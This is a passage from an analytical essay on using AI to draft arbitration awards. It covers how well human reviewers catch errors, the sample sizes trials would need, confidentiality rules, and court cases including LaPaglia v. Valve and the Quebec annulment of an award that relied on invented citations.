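Suppose that e is 10%, d is 40% and f is 2%. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 40 of them and misses 60. The other 900 are right, and the reviewer spoils 18. That leaves 78 wrong awards, or 7.8%, so the review has removed only about a fifth of the errors. The table varies these invented values:

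| AI's error rate (e) | Errors caught (d) | Correct drafts spoiled (f) | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 2% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% | 10.8% |
| 2% | 40% | 2% | 3.2% |

In the last two rows, review makes the results worse. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct drafts improves the results only if the AI is wrong more than about 4.8% of the time. If the AI's error rate falls below that, the reviewer has to get better too or change fewer drafts.

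The Los Angeles figures suggest that spoiled drafts are a real problem. On the last-payment question, the assistant's error rate was 13% and the students' final error rate was 12%. If the students caught half of the assistant's mistakes, the formula implies that they also changed about 6% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

The formula treats all errors as equal, but some matter more than others. A reviewer who misses small slips but always notices when the software has awarded the money to the wrong party is well worth paying. How closely reviewers check may also depend on how often they see the software make mistakes. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind (2025)* includes a model of judges' behaviour which assumes that people follow an algorithm less as they see more of its mistakes. If that is right, an arbitrator who has signed 50 good drafts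 in a row is more likely to sign a bad one than an arbitrator who has recently seen mistakes.

### How many cases a trial needs

An institution might hope to settle the matter with a pilot of a few dozen cases. That is far too few. Suppose the software decides 90% of cases correctly and human arbitrators 85%, a difference that would matter a great deal to the parties. A conventional study accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Those choices give the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of cases in each group:

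n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The study would therefore need about 1,360 cases in total, but in February 2026 the AI Arbitrator had only one. In a pilot with 30 cases in each group, the software would get about 27 right and the arbitrators 25 or 26. The arbitrators would come out ahead by luck in roughly one such pilot out of five.

A better design has the AI and a human decide the same cases without seeing each other's work. Neither can then get easier cases by chance, and only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong count towards the difference in accuracy. If those make up 10% of the total, about 310 cases are enough to detect the same difference between 90% and 85% accuracy.

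The institution could start with closed documents-only cases that the developers had never used, with the awards removed. The software would decide each file several times, with the order of the parties' submissions reversed in some runs, to test its consistency. Two arbitrators would separately decide the same file, to show how often humans agree. All the decisions would then need a common format, since a panel could probably recognise AI prose. A panel of experienced lawyers would mark them against criteria fixed in advance, without knowing which came from the software. When a new model came out, the institution could run it on the same files within days, without paying the arbitrators again.

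Measuring the review requires another group of arbitrators, who would receive the AI's drafts and have the same few days as in a real case. The share of wrong drafts they corrected would give d, and the share of right drafts they made wrong would give f. Planting extra errors would allow the trial to use fewer files, but it would also make the review look better than it is, because arbitrators who kept finding mistakes would soon read more suspiciously than they do at work.

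To learn whether losing parties would accept the result, the institution would need live cases rather than closed files. Both sides would have to agree that the arbitrator would be randomly assigned to receive an AI draft or work without one. The institution could then record how many losing parties paid without a court order, and ask losing parties whether they thought the arbitrator had understood their case.

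## Privacy: easier trials and weaker scrutiny

An institution that wanted to run such a trial would already hold the closed files, while a university researcher would have to ask for them because arbitration records are not public. In their third premise, Broyde and Mei treat this privacy as an advantage, since a failure out of public view harms fewer people. But it also makes it hard for anyone outside the institution to learn whether the tool works.

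### What the rules keep private

Privacy in the narrow sense means that outsiders may not attend an arbitration hearing, although they can attend a court hearing. Confidentiality means that participants may not disclose what they learned. The Law Commission (2023), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes confidentiality in terms of who has access to information and for what purposes. Secrecy of method means that outsiders, and sometimes the parties too, do not learn how the arbitrator reached the decision.

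Arbitration hearings are normally private, but confidentiality varies more than many users expect. Under the AAA's construction rules, which the American Bar Association quotes, the AAA and the arbitrator must keep everything about the case confidential. The rule does not bind the parties, although the arbitrator can order them to keep quiet if either side asks. Without such an order or a promise in the contract, the warehouse owner could post the award online, while the arbitrator could not mention it to a colleague. Other rules differ:

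| Rules or law | Must the arbitrator keep the case confidential? | Must the parties, if they have agreed nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| AAA construction and commercial rules | Yes | No |
| ICC rules of 2026 | Yes | No |
| London, Singapore and Hong Kong institutions | Yes | Yes |
| English law | Yes | Yes |

The ICC considered making its cases confidential by default in 2026 but decided against it. Akin explains that parties who wanted something else would have had to contract out and negotiate exceptions. England's Arbitration Act doesn't mention confidentiality, but Mondaq reports that judges have held that parties and arbitrators have an implied duty to maintain it. Travers Smith reports that the Law Commission chose not to write that duty into the Act, partly because no single rule suits every kind of case and the list of exceptions is still growing.

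How an arbitrator reached a decision stays secret mostly as a by-product of other rules. An arbitrator in the fast track need not give reasons, and the AAA does not show the parties the AI's draft. Horton told Bloomberg Government that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning either. Two companies may have good reason to hide their prices from competitors, but neither benefits when they cannot find out why one of them lost.

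### The case for a private trial

Judges have faced a public backlash over AI errors in their rulings. An arbitrator who missed a similar error would usually hear about it only from the parties and the institution, which makes it easier for arbitrators to volunteer for an AI trial. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, still lists confidentiality among the most cited advantages of arbitration, so an AI trial that published every file would probably attract few businesses. But under the AAA's ordinary rules a disappointed party may complain in public, and a party that challenges the award in court will usually put it on the public record.

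Privacy also protects the documents. The roofer may have to reveal his wages, suppliers and profit margin to prove what the repair should cost. In court, a competitor could often read those papers, but in arbitration they can stay within one institution's system. This makes it safer to give the software the complete file instead of a redacted one.

An award that contains an AI error also binds only the two parties and sets no precedent. By contrast, if a court misreads a common contract clause, other judges may follow the mistake until a higher court corrects it.

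This last advantage is weaker for software than for people, because software can repeat a mistake without any precedent. Suppose 5% of construction arbitrators misinterpret a standard clause on late notice. If 200 different arbitrators each decide one case that turns on the clause, about ten awards will be wrong. If one AI model drafts all 200 awards and misinterprets the clause, it may get every draft wrong, and the parties will depend on the human reviewers to catch the error. Each losing party sees only its own award, so only the institution can see that the same error appears in all 200.

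### What outsiders cannot count

Nobody outside the arbitral institutions knows how often arbitrators use AI. Sarah Reynolds, a lawyer at Kaplan & Grady, told Bloomberg Government that confidentiality makes the extent of its use unclear. Surveys help a little, but they depend on arbitrators to report their own use.

Court cases give a misleading picture because the errors that reach court are the visible ones. A party can show a judge an invented precedent in an award, but can only suspect that the software undervalued its evidence. In 2026 a Canadian court set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asked how anyone could detect such overreliance without glaring problems such as hallucinations. Even a complete list of court challenges would not give an error rate without the number of awards in which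 arbitrators used AI. Five challenges in a year would be alarming if that number were 50 and reassuring if it were 50,000, although the list would omit most errors in either case.

Bias is even harder to detect from outside. If an AI tool for drafting awards tended to favour whichever side wrote the contract, no one could tell from a single award. A researcher would need hundreds of awards, and the evidence in each case, to work out whether the tool was biased or those parties had the stronger cases.

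The institutions also control the material used to build these systems. A rival without the AAA's archive of awards would struggle to copy the AI Arbitrator. Gorer points out that because awards are often confidential, the data behind such a system may be incomplete, selective or curated by the institution. If past arbitrators consistently favoured certain clauses or industry practices, the software may learn to do the same. An outsider cannot check this without knowing which awards the developers used and which they left out.

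Some awards are available. Resnik, in *Diffusing Disputes* (2015), notes that subscribers to the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw can search partly redacted awards that the AAA supplies. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which runs arbitrations between investors and brokers in the United States, publishes all its awards. Brokerage firms have continued to arbitrate there, which is some evidence that an arbitration system can survive publication. However, FINRA regulates those firms, and they are less free to leave than two businesses choosing a forum.

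### Case files in outside AI services

An arbitrator who pastes the surveyor's report into a public chatbot sends a copy to the company that runs it. Depending on the terms of service, that company may store the text, let employees review it or use it to train a later model. The parties may never find out. The AAA's confidentiality rule covers "all matters relating to the arbitration", so an arbitrator who did this without the parties' consent would probably break it, even though the rule does not mention software.

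California addressed the risk for lawyers in a law it enacted in September 2026. According to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), an attorney may not enter confidential or other nonpublic information into a generative AI system unless access is restricted to the attorney and authorised people who have a duty to protect the information. The law's list of personal information includes medical and financial details, dates of birth, and the addresses of parties and witnesses. Its section on arbitrators covers delegation and disclosure but has no matching rule about confidential data. The rule for attorneys might not cover an attorney who serves as an arbitrator either, because it applies to the practice of law, and deciding a case as a neutral is arguably not practising law.

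A closed system run by an institution is safer, but it may still depend on an outside supplier. The AAA's tool runs on OpenAI's models, so the privacy of a file depends partly on the agreement between the two organisations. In an ordinary arbitration, the parties can protect themselves through the procedural order that approves the tool, which could bar the supplier from training on the file, limit who may see it, and set a date for its deletion.

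### What private decisions cost the public

Economists and lawyers were arguing about the public cost of private judging long before AI. Landes and Posner (1978), in *Adjudication as a Private Good*, divided a court's work into two services. One is settling the dispute. The other is making rules, because a written decision tells other people how similar disputes are likely to end. (This Posner is Richard, who as a judge later made the remark about trial by battle.)

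Landes and Posner thought a private market could settle disputes well. Parties would choose judges they both trusted, and a judge with a reputation for favouritism would get no work. Rules are different because nobody owns them. If the parties to the roof dispute pay an arbitrator to explain exactly when a phone call counts as notice, every other roofer, owner and competing arbitrator can use the explanation for free. An arbitrator may even prefer to leave the law unclear, since clear rules lead to fewer disputes and fewer fees.

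Landes and Posner considered whether private judges might write good opinions anyway, as advertising, but they found that the AAA did not advertise this way and knew of no other group that did. They also expected competing judges to produce conflicting rules, with no higher court to reconcile them. Trade associations are an exception. They can charge all their members for the cost of making rules, and some treat their awards as precedents and provide for appeals.

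Landes and Posner were not persuaded by the complaint that people who use arbitration free-ride on law made by the courts. Taxpayers fund the courts, so litigants get the same law and a free judge, while the parties to an arbitration pay for their own. This answers the complaint about money, but not the concern that courts could make fewer new rules if a whole class of disputes left them. Landes and Posner thought arbitration mostly handled cases where the law was already clear, which would limit the loss. But the law on a clause can become unclear when building methods or standard contracts change, and a court can clarify it only if somebody brings a case.

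AI changes part of this economic argument. Parties used to pay for several hours of an arbitrator's time to get written reasons. Software can draft them in minutes, and the AAA's tool already produces brief reasons for every award. Confidentiality, more than cost, would then keep those reasons from helping anyone else. Publishing them would still leave the problem of conflicting rules, and courts would not have to follow any of them.

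In *Against Settlement*, Fiss (1984), a Yale law professor, objected to the idea that courts exist mainly to end quarrels. He argued that judges are public officials whose job is to interpret the values in the Constitution and statutes and bring reality into line with them. When parties settle, he wrote, "society gets less than what appears". For example, settling a school desegregation case might bring peace without racial equality.

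Fiss was arguing against settlement, and only part of his argument applies to arbitration, where somebody does decide who is right. But an arbitrator is a stranger whom the parties chose, and has no public duty to develop the law. Fiss anticipated the objection that many disputes matter far less than a desegregation case. He agreed that cases differ greatly in importance but doubted that anyone could sort them in advance by subject, because what matters is often the parties' wealth or the need for an authoritative ruling. The roofer's $20,000 dispute over a leaking roof could depend on a notice clause that appears in thousands of contracts.

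Others have been less pessimistic about sorting disputes between arbitration and court. Hensler and Khatam proposed that private disputes may go to arbitration while those with a public policy dimension belong in court, according to Disputing's *Public Litigation, Private Arbitration*. Noll, a law professor, responded that the allocation depends mainly on how much the law allows people to arbitrate, since many have strong incentives to arbitrate everything. Issacharoff and Klonoff, in *The Public Value of Settlement*, suggested that Fiss perhaps relied too heavily on courts to express public values. Legislatures and regulators can also express some of those values.

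Resnik, also at Yale, raises a different objection that applies even to cases with no new point of law. Courts enforce awards, so an arbitrator exercises a power that comes from the state, and she argues that the public has a constitutional right to watch people use such power. Open proceedings let outsiders judge whether the decision-maker treats people fairly. She is concerned mostly with consumers and employees who never chose arbitration, and says she is not focusing on international trade cases. Her argument is weaker for two businesses that bargained over their arbitration clause.

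Much of what happens in the courts Resnik defends is also private. As Landes and Posner noted, most court cases settle before judgment, and Resnik herself criticises judges for adopting private methods. Moving a case to arbitration therefore often replaces a confidential settlement with a confidential award. Still, outsiders can normally read a court file, and a judge who used AI badly would leave evidence in it.

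### Opening the record

Institutions could start by publishing the number of AI-assisted awards and the share in which the human arbitrator changed the winner or the amount in the AI's draft. Once there were more than a few cases, these figures would reveal nothing about any party, so confidentiality is a poor excuse for withholding them. They would need careful reading, because a change rate of 3% could mean that the drafts were excellent or that the arbitrators hardly looked at them.

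Outsiders would learn more from redacted awards. Researchers could check the citations and see whether similar facts led to similar results. But they could not tell whether the software had ignored the roofer's phone call, because nothing in the award would show that it had been left out. Redaction can also fail to hide the parties' identities in a small market. A local builder would recognise a warehouse with a new roof, a punctured seam and an air-conditioning contractor, even without the names.

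Legislatures can require disclosure, as California has done for consumer arbitration since 2003. The California Code of Civil Procedure's *Section 1281.96* (2015) requires arbitration companies to publish a searchable report every quarter on their cases from the past five years. The report must identify the business, the type of dispute, the winner, the sums claimed and awarded, and the arbitrator's name and fee. It must also show how many earlier cases the business has had with that arbitration company. A 2019 amendment added overall figures on arbitrators' ethnicity, gender and other characteristics, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2025).

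These reports would answer only some of the questions that AI raises:

| Question | Does California's report answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the arbitrator decide on documents alone? | Yes |
| How long did the case take? | Yes |
| Who won, and how much? | Yes, if the company fills in the field |
| Did software draft the award? | No |
| Did the arbitrator change the draft? | No |
| What were the reasons? | No |

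Compliance has been poor. Resnik cites a 2013 study that found only 11 of 26 arbitration providers had filed any of the required information. The California statute says the legislature intends companies to comply, but it sets no penalty. The AAA was among the more compliant providers, yet when Resnik's team examined its data for 2009 to 2014, the entries named a winner in only 34% of the claims that ended in an award. Judicate West's *Consumer Arbitration Disclosures* (2024) includes a malpractice claim against the health company Kaiser. The entry lists the amount claimed as "unknown" and the outcome as pending, but it does show that Kaiser paid the whole $9,670 fee and had 433 previous cases with Judicate West.

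Even such limited data can be useful. Resnik's team used the AAA's reports to work out that, apart from one law firm's mass filings, consumers had brought just 134 claims against the phone company AT&T in five years. Adding fields for the AI tool, its version and any change to the draft would take little work. The statute would not cover the AI Arbitrator's current cases, which are between businesses, but the AAA told Bloomberg Government that it expects the tool to expand into consumer and employment disputes, where the reporting duty could apply.

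Audits by outside researchers would provide the best evidence, because an auditor could compare the submissions, the AI's draft and the signed award. As a precedent, Resnik mentions a study for which the AAA let researchers review the full files of 217 cases. The AAA's confidentiality rule allows disclosure that the parties have agreed to. Both sides must already sign up for the AI procedure, so the AAA could ask for consent to audits at the same time. The researchers would have to draw the sample themselves and be free to publish without the AAA's approval, because otherwise readers could not tell whether good results were due to the system or to the selection of files.

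## Finality: which AI errors a court will correct

An award would still bind the parties even if an outside auditor found it wrong and published the finding. Once the arbitrator has signed it, normally only a court can undo it, and courts seldom do. The fourth premise of the case for AI in arbitration is that this finality is an advantage, because it ends the dispute. The premise holds for most mistakes, including serious ones. It is weaker when the losing party can show that the arbitrator left the work to AI, as a Quebec court found in April 2026.

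### The grounds for setting an award aside

Setting an award aside is called vacating it in the US and annulling it in Quebec. Section 10 of the FAA lets a US court vacate an award if a party obtained it by corruption, fraud or "undue means", or if an arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt. The court may also vacate an award if the arbitrators refused to hear material evidence or otherwise misbehaved in a way that harmed a party's rights. The last ground applies if the arbitrators "exceeded their powers", or used them so badly that they never made a final and definite award. The College of Commercial Arbitrators' *Beware of Generative AI* warns that careless use of AI could bring an award under the grounds covering undue means, misbehaviour or arbitrators' powers.

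The parties cannot add to this list in federal court. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and tenant had agreed that a judge could correct the arbitrator's legal errors. The US Supreme Court refused to enforce that term because it read the Act's grounds as exclusive. It left open the possibility of broader review under state law, and later that year California's highest court allowed parties to agree to such review under the state's arbitration statute.

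Other countries use similar lists. Article 34 of the UNCITRAL Model Law lists the grounds on which courts at the seat may set an award aside. Article V of the New York Convention lists the grounds on which courts elsewhere may refuse to enforce it. If one country's courts refuse, the award can still be enforced in others.

| Complaint | FAA, section 10 | New York Convention, article V | Model Law, article 34 |
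|---|---|---|---|
| A party could not present its case | (a)(3) | (1)(b) | (2)(a)(ii) |
| The award decides matters the parties did not submit | (a)(4) | (1)(c) | (2)(a)(iii) |
| The tribunal or procedure was not the one agreed | Usually (a)(4) | (1)(d) | (2)(a)(iv) |
| The award conflicts with public policy | Not listed | (2)(b) | (2)(b)(ii) |
| The arbitrator got the law wrong | Not a ground | Not a ground | Not a ground |

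The last row matters most for AI. If the arbitrator excuses the roofer for missing the contract's seven-day deadline and awards $20,000 instead of the legally correct $14,000, the owner loses $6,000 to a mistake of law and can do nothing about it. In *Floyd v. Elco Administrative Services*, a federal court in California repeated the Supreme Court's rule that "an error—or even a serious error" is not enough to overturn an award.

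Federal courts in California will also vacate an award that is "completely irrational" or shows "manifest disregard of the law". Manifest disregard generally requires that the arbitrator knew the law and chose to ignore it. It usually doesn't cover an arbitrator who trusts a case that ChatGPT made up, because he believes he is following the law.

Courts' restraint in reviewing awards keeps arbitration from becoming the first round of a lawsuit. England is a partial exception. Its Arbitration Act allows some appeals on points of law, but the parties can exclude them, and many institutions' rules do so.

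### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, an online store owned by Valve. In October 2023 he filed a claim with the AAA, alleging that Valve had broken competition law and made him overpay by about $3,267. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard it with 22 other customers' claims over ten days in December 2024. The parties filed their last written arguments on 23 December, and on 7 January 2025 Saydah issued a 29-page award that gave LaPaglia nothing.

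Morrow (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked a federal court on LaPaglia's behalf to cancel the award. Two of the petition's three complaints did not involve AI: Saydah had combined the claims although the contract required all parties' consent, and he had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share. The third was that he had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The contract promised a neutral arbitrator who would give written reasons, so Morrow argued that an arbitrator who let software decide had exceeded his powers.

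Her evidence was circumstantial. During breaks in the hearing, Saydah had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article about his aviation club. He had also said he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos Islands, and he issued the award on the day he was due to leave. The award contained statements about the games market that, according to Morrow, neither side had put in evidence. One described the platform Roblox as having "more mature content like horror elements", which Morrow called false because Roblox was a children's game. A law clerk also pasted the Roblox paragraph into ChatGPT and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. ChatGPT answered that AI was more likely, citing awkward phrasing and repetition.

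Most of this is weak evidence. A person could write 29 pages in fifteen days, especially if they began during the hearing. Roblox hosts user-made games, including some popular horror games, so the sentence may have been clumsy but true.

A passage that Morrow quoted for another reason is more suspicious. According to the award, Sony and Microsoft had joined forces on cloud gaming "just last year", but they announced that partnership in May 2019, more than five years before the award. The wording suggests that the passage came from a text written in 2020. A language model could have reproduced it, or a person could have copied it from an old article.

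The ChatGPT test was the weakest evidence, because nobody knew how often such a test is wrong. Suppose it flags 80% of passages written by AI and 20% of those written by people, and that arbitrators use AI to write 20 awards out of 100. The test would flag 16 of those 20 and 16 of the 80 that people wrote, so a flagged award would be as likely to have been written by a person as by AI. The clerk had also picked a paragraph that already looked odd, which makes a false alarm more likely.

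The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* gave the reliance on ChatGPT as one reason for calling the claim "iffy". The post also quoted Valve's reply, in which Valve pointed out that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for citing cases that AI had invented, and that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that did not contain it. Neither point helps establish who wrote the award, but both could have made a judge less willing to trust the petition.

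LaPaglia might have done better to object to the arbitrator's use of outside facts, because he would not have had to prove that they came from AI. If an arbitrator relies on material that neither side has seen, the loser has no chance to answer it, whatever its source. LaPaglia would still have had to show that the facts mattered, which is difficult for a passing remark about Roblox.

No federal judge has ruled on any of this. On 9 December 2025, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) for lack of jurisdiction. The FAA governs how courts treat awards, but it does not by itself give federal courts the power to hear a case. A federal court can hear a petition to vacate an award only if the petition raises a question of federal law or the dispute is between citizens of different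 states over more than $75,000.

LaPaglia had neither ground for federal jurisdiction. His original claims arose under federal competition law, but since the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Badgerow v. Walters*, judges deciding whether they have jurisdiction may look only at the request to vacate, not at the dispute behind it. The award was for zero dollars, and his damages, even tripled, came to $9,800.16. He argued that he could also have won at least $65,200 in lawyers' fees, which would have brought the total to $75,000.16, just over the $75,000 threshold. The judge held that she could not count the sums at stake in the arbitration.

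According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June 2025. Judge Montenegro noted this but did not say what, if anything, that court had decided about AI.

The same obstacle will keep most small cases out of federal court. Institutions are trying AI first on modest claims decided on documents, and neither the roofer nor the owner could have a federal judge review a $14,000 award without another basis for jurisdiction. State courts will hear those challenges instead. Federal rulings on AI awards may therefore come from larger disputes, where arbitrators use different tools in different ways.

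### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

The Quebec case began with a much larger claim. A company called Osman provided accommodation and care for adults under contract with a public health authority in Montreal. It said the authority owed it about CAD 1.2 million for a period when it kept places available but received no payment. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021.

Osman's contracts incorporated a national agreement negotiated by its trade association, ARIHQ. Under that agreement, a provider had 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement. ARIHQ sent the notice on 1 August 2024, nearly three years after the refusal. The parties chose an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from a list of ten. He held a half-day hearing and, in August 2025, dismissed the claim as late without deciding whether the authority owed the money.

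Osman and ARIHQ asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award for two reasons. In its judgment of 22 April 2026, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the court rejected one and accepted the other.

They first argued that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy. Quebec's Civil Code forbids people to agree on their own limitation period (the time a person has to sue), which is normally three years for a breach of contract. Judge Martin Sheehan replied that an arbitrator's error of law is no ground for annulment, even if the error concerns a rule of public policy. A court must decide whether the result is intolerable and cannot review whether the reasoning was correct. He added that the result was defensible anyway, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a construction contract clause that gave a contractor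 120 days to notify a claim. Such a notice is a condition for having a claim at all and does not shorten the time for suing.

The second argument concerned the sources Jeanniot cited in his own analysis: an article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. He cited no other authorities except in his summaries of the parties' positions. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers of the three decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the award did not exist. A real decision with a similar reference concerned a 30-day deadline set by statute, so it did not support his point about deadlines set by contract.

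The health authority objected that nobody had called an expert to prove the use of AI. Judge Sheehan answered that a fact in a civil case need only be more likely than not, and that the reference numbers were sufficient evidence on their own. He concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to review the outcome.

Quebec's code does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulling an award, and Judge Sheehan agreed with the health authority that it is not one. But the code does allow annulment when the parties did not get the arbitration procedure they agreed on. He reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator expect that person to decide. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because a judge often realizes a first impression was wrong only when trying to justify it. An arbitrator must also keep the deliberations secret, so that the award reflects nobody else's opinion.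 The arbitrator may use clerks, researchers and translators, or consult colleagues, provided the arbitrator remains responsible for the text.

Before annulling an award for a breach of procedure, the court must consider how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award. Here the false authorities were central to the reasoning, and Judge Sheehan thought a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have led Jeanniot to reconsider. The judge annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

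Some of his general remarks about AI are out of date or too broad. He described software as following a fixed logic towards a predetermined result, which does not describe a language model well. He also wrote that anything given to an AI tool enters its database and may appear in answers to other users, but closed systems can prevent that. The ruling does not depend on these remarks, because the invented sources would have been just as damaging in a perfectly confidential system.

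There is no sign of an appeal so far. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) treats the decision as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The decision comes from a trial court and does not bind courts abroad. Still, Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Quebec ground for annulment closely follows the agreed-procedure ground in the New York Convention and the Model Law. Gleiss Lutz's *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co* expects that German courts may take notice.

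### Why a human's mistake survives

The court's two answers seem strange together. It annulled an award in which Jeanniot reached a defensible view of the 90-day limit using invented cases. If he had read real cases, misunderstood them all and reached an indefensible view, the award would probably have stood.

Courts protect the process the parties agreed to, and leave them with whatever answer it produces. Osman and the health authority accepted the risk that their chosen arbitrator would get the law wrong, but not the risk that he would let something else write his reasons and never check them. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an operation by a particular surgeon accepts that it may go badly, but can still complain if a stranger performs it, even if it goes well.

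This defence works only if Jeanniot delegated the decision, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that he did not check his sources. He might have made up his own mind after the hearing and then asked a chatbot for cases to support it, which would have produced the same award. Judge Sheehan's point about writing gives the defence some support, since an arbitrator who never looks up his authorities has not tested his first impression against them. But many human arbitrators also decide first and look for support afterwards, and courts do not annul their awards for that.

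It is also doubtful that the false sources changed the result. A careful arbitrator might have found the Court of Appeal's construction case and become more confident that the claim was late. But another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently in another dispute, so the outcome was not certain. Judge Sheehan accepted a probable effect on the result as enough. According to Wolters Kluwer, some courts applying the New York Convention require the objecting party to show that the outcome would have been different without the irregularity. Under that stricter test, Osman might well have lost.

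An American court could be even harder to persuade. Two months before the Quebec judgment, Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubted a hallucinated citation alone "would be enough" to vacate an award under the FAA. His view is compatible with the judgment, because he was talking about a citation, whereas Jeanniot had no genuine authority for his analysis. The governing texts also differ. The FAA has no separate ground for a departure from the agreed procedure, so a US challenger would have to argue that the arbitrator misbehaved or exceeded his powers. *AI and Exceeding Power* (Pashaeva, 2025) links excess of powers to the Model Law's rule on awards that go beyond the parties' submission. That rule is an awkward fit for an arbitrator who answered the right question but let software do the work.

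American law does give such a challenger some arguments. The Supreme Court has held that an arbitrator's reading of a contract stands, however bad, as long as he was arguably interpreting it. A lawyer could argue that an arbitrator who signed a machine's interpretation without reading it was not interpreting anything. Morrow also relied on *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), in which the chairman of a three-member panel had lied about being a lawyer. The Ninth Circuit vacated the award even though nobody could tell whether his presence had affected the result. This is fairly close to the Quebec reasoning, since the parties had not received the kind of decision-maker they were promised. But lying about one's qualifications is worse than using a chatbot carelessly, and a US judge could easily treat the false citations as another serious error that the parties must accept.

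Many parties who lose arbitrations in the US would be unable to make this argument, because the award may not cite any sources. Jeanniot had to disclose his sources to the parties in a reasoned award, but an arbitrator in the AAA's fast track can award the roofer $14,000 without citing anything.

### One false citation, a clean draft, and consent

Suppose the arbitrator in the roof dispute does give reasons, relying on the contract's seven-day clause, two genuine cases and a third that does not exist. This award would almost certainly survive in the United States and probably in Quebec. Judge Sheehan expressly allowed for awards in which the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue, and the law firm Gowling WLG reads the judgment as leaving courts free to uphold an award when the breach could not reasonably have affected the outcome. The result under the Quebec approach depends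 on what the false case was used to support, so one invented precedent among ten could still invalidate the award if it was the only support for the point on which the owner lost.

A draft with real sources, correct arithmetic and good prose is much harder to challenge, even if the arbitrator signed it without opening the file. The best evidence of delegation would be the software's logs, earlier versions of the document or a bill showing that the arbitrator spent 20 minutes on 3,000 pages. The loser normally has none of these. An arbitrator on a fixed fee may keep no record of hours, and courts are reluctant to let parties question arbitrators about how they reached a decision. The secrecy of deliberations, which Judge Sheehan gave as a reason against delegation, also helps to conceal it.

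The deadlines for challenging an award are also short. In Quebec, a party has three months after receiving the award. Under the FAA, it has three months after the award is filed or delivered. In *Move*, the Ninth Circuit allowed a challenge that came years late because the chairman's lie had stayed hidden, but a party can't count on such an exception.

The rule therefore mostly catches careless arbitrators. Jeffrey Hamera, a partner at Duane Morris, told Simson that the Quebec arbitrator "wasn't following current practices" on checking citations, and called the case something of an anomaly. Current models invent fewer sources, and software can check automatically whether a case exists. An arbitrator who delegates a decision to AI can use that check to remove the evidence without doing any more of the deciding. Rules that forbid delegation in advance may influence honest arbitrators, but they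 don't make a breach easier to prove.

If both parties agreed to the use of AI, the Quebec argument largely fails, because they received the procedure they asked for. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* concludes that such parties would have very limited room to seek annulment. Under the AAA's AI-led rules, for example, both sides accept that the software makes a preliminary decision, so the loser could not object to that. An objection would be possible if the human arbitrator never carried out the promised review, but the loser would face the same problem of proof as before.

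The Ninth Circuit has held that parties cannot contract out of section 10's grounds for vacating an award, so a clause accepting all AI errors in advance would not protect an award obtained by fraud. The parties' agreement may not be enough to make an award enforceable when no human decides the case. *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026) concludes, like Horton, that courts cannot enforce such awards under the FAA as it now stands. Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can't Issue Confirmable Awards* reaches the same conclusion. Its writer had begun an article with Evans, but they disagreed about method and stopped working together.

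Finality is therefore strongest when both parties accept an AI draft and a human really reviews it. It is weakest when AI alone makes the award, which is also when the parties would save the most on arbitrators' pay.

### Whether an appeal would help

*Hall Street* prevents parties from agreeing to have a federal judge correct legal errors, but they can still agree to an appeal before other arbitrators. The AAA has offered such appeals since 2013. If both sides have agreed to one, the loser can ask an appeal tribunal to correct a material and prejudicial error of law or a clearly erroneous finding of fact.

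An appeal of this kind avoids much of the trouble over proof, because the owner of the warehouse would need to show only that the award had misapplied the seven-day clause, not who or what had misread it. A court with the power to review errors might also uphold a decision it found correct despite a breach of procedure, as Judge Sheehan observed, though he did not have to settle the point. In Osman's case, an appeal tribunal could have disregarded the invented cases, considered the real ones and ruled on the 90-day limit itself. Instead, the parties had to start again with a new arbitrator, nearly five years after Osman first asked for payment.

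Optional appeals can cost more than the errors they correct. Suppose that 100 small cases produce eight wrong awards, each off by $6,000, and that 20 losing parties appeal at $3,000 each. Even if all eight wronged parties are among them and the appeal tribunal corrects every error, the parties have spent $60,000 to correct $48,000 in errors. If the average error were $600,000, as it might be in claims of several million dollars, the same eight corrections would be worth $4.8 million, and the parties could afford much better appeal arbitrators. Optional appeals therefore suit large cases, but institutions are trying AI mostly on small ones.

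A cheaper safeguard for small cases would be to give the parties a few days to check the award's citations before it became final. Osman's lawyers could have found the false reference numbers in an afternoon. The ICC already examines draft awards before its arbitrators issue them, and any institution could add an automatic search for cases that do not exist. Neither step would catch a real case that the software had misread. An appeal tribunal could catch such an error if its members did not prepare using the same model.

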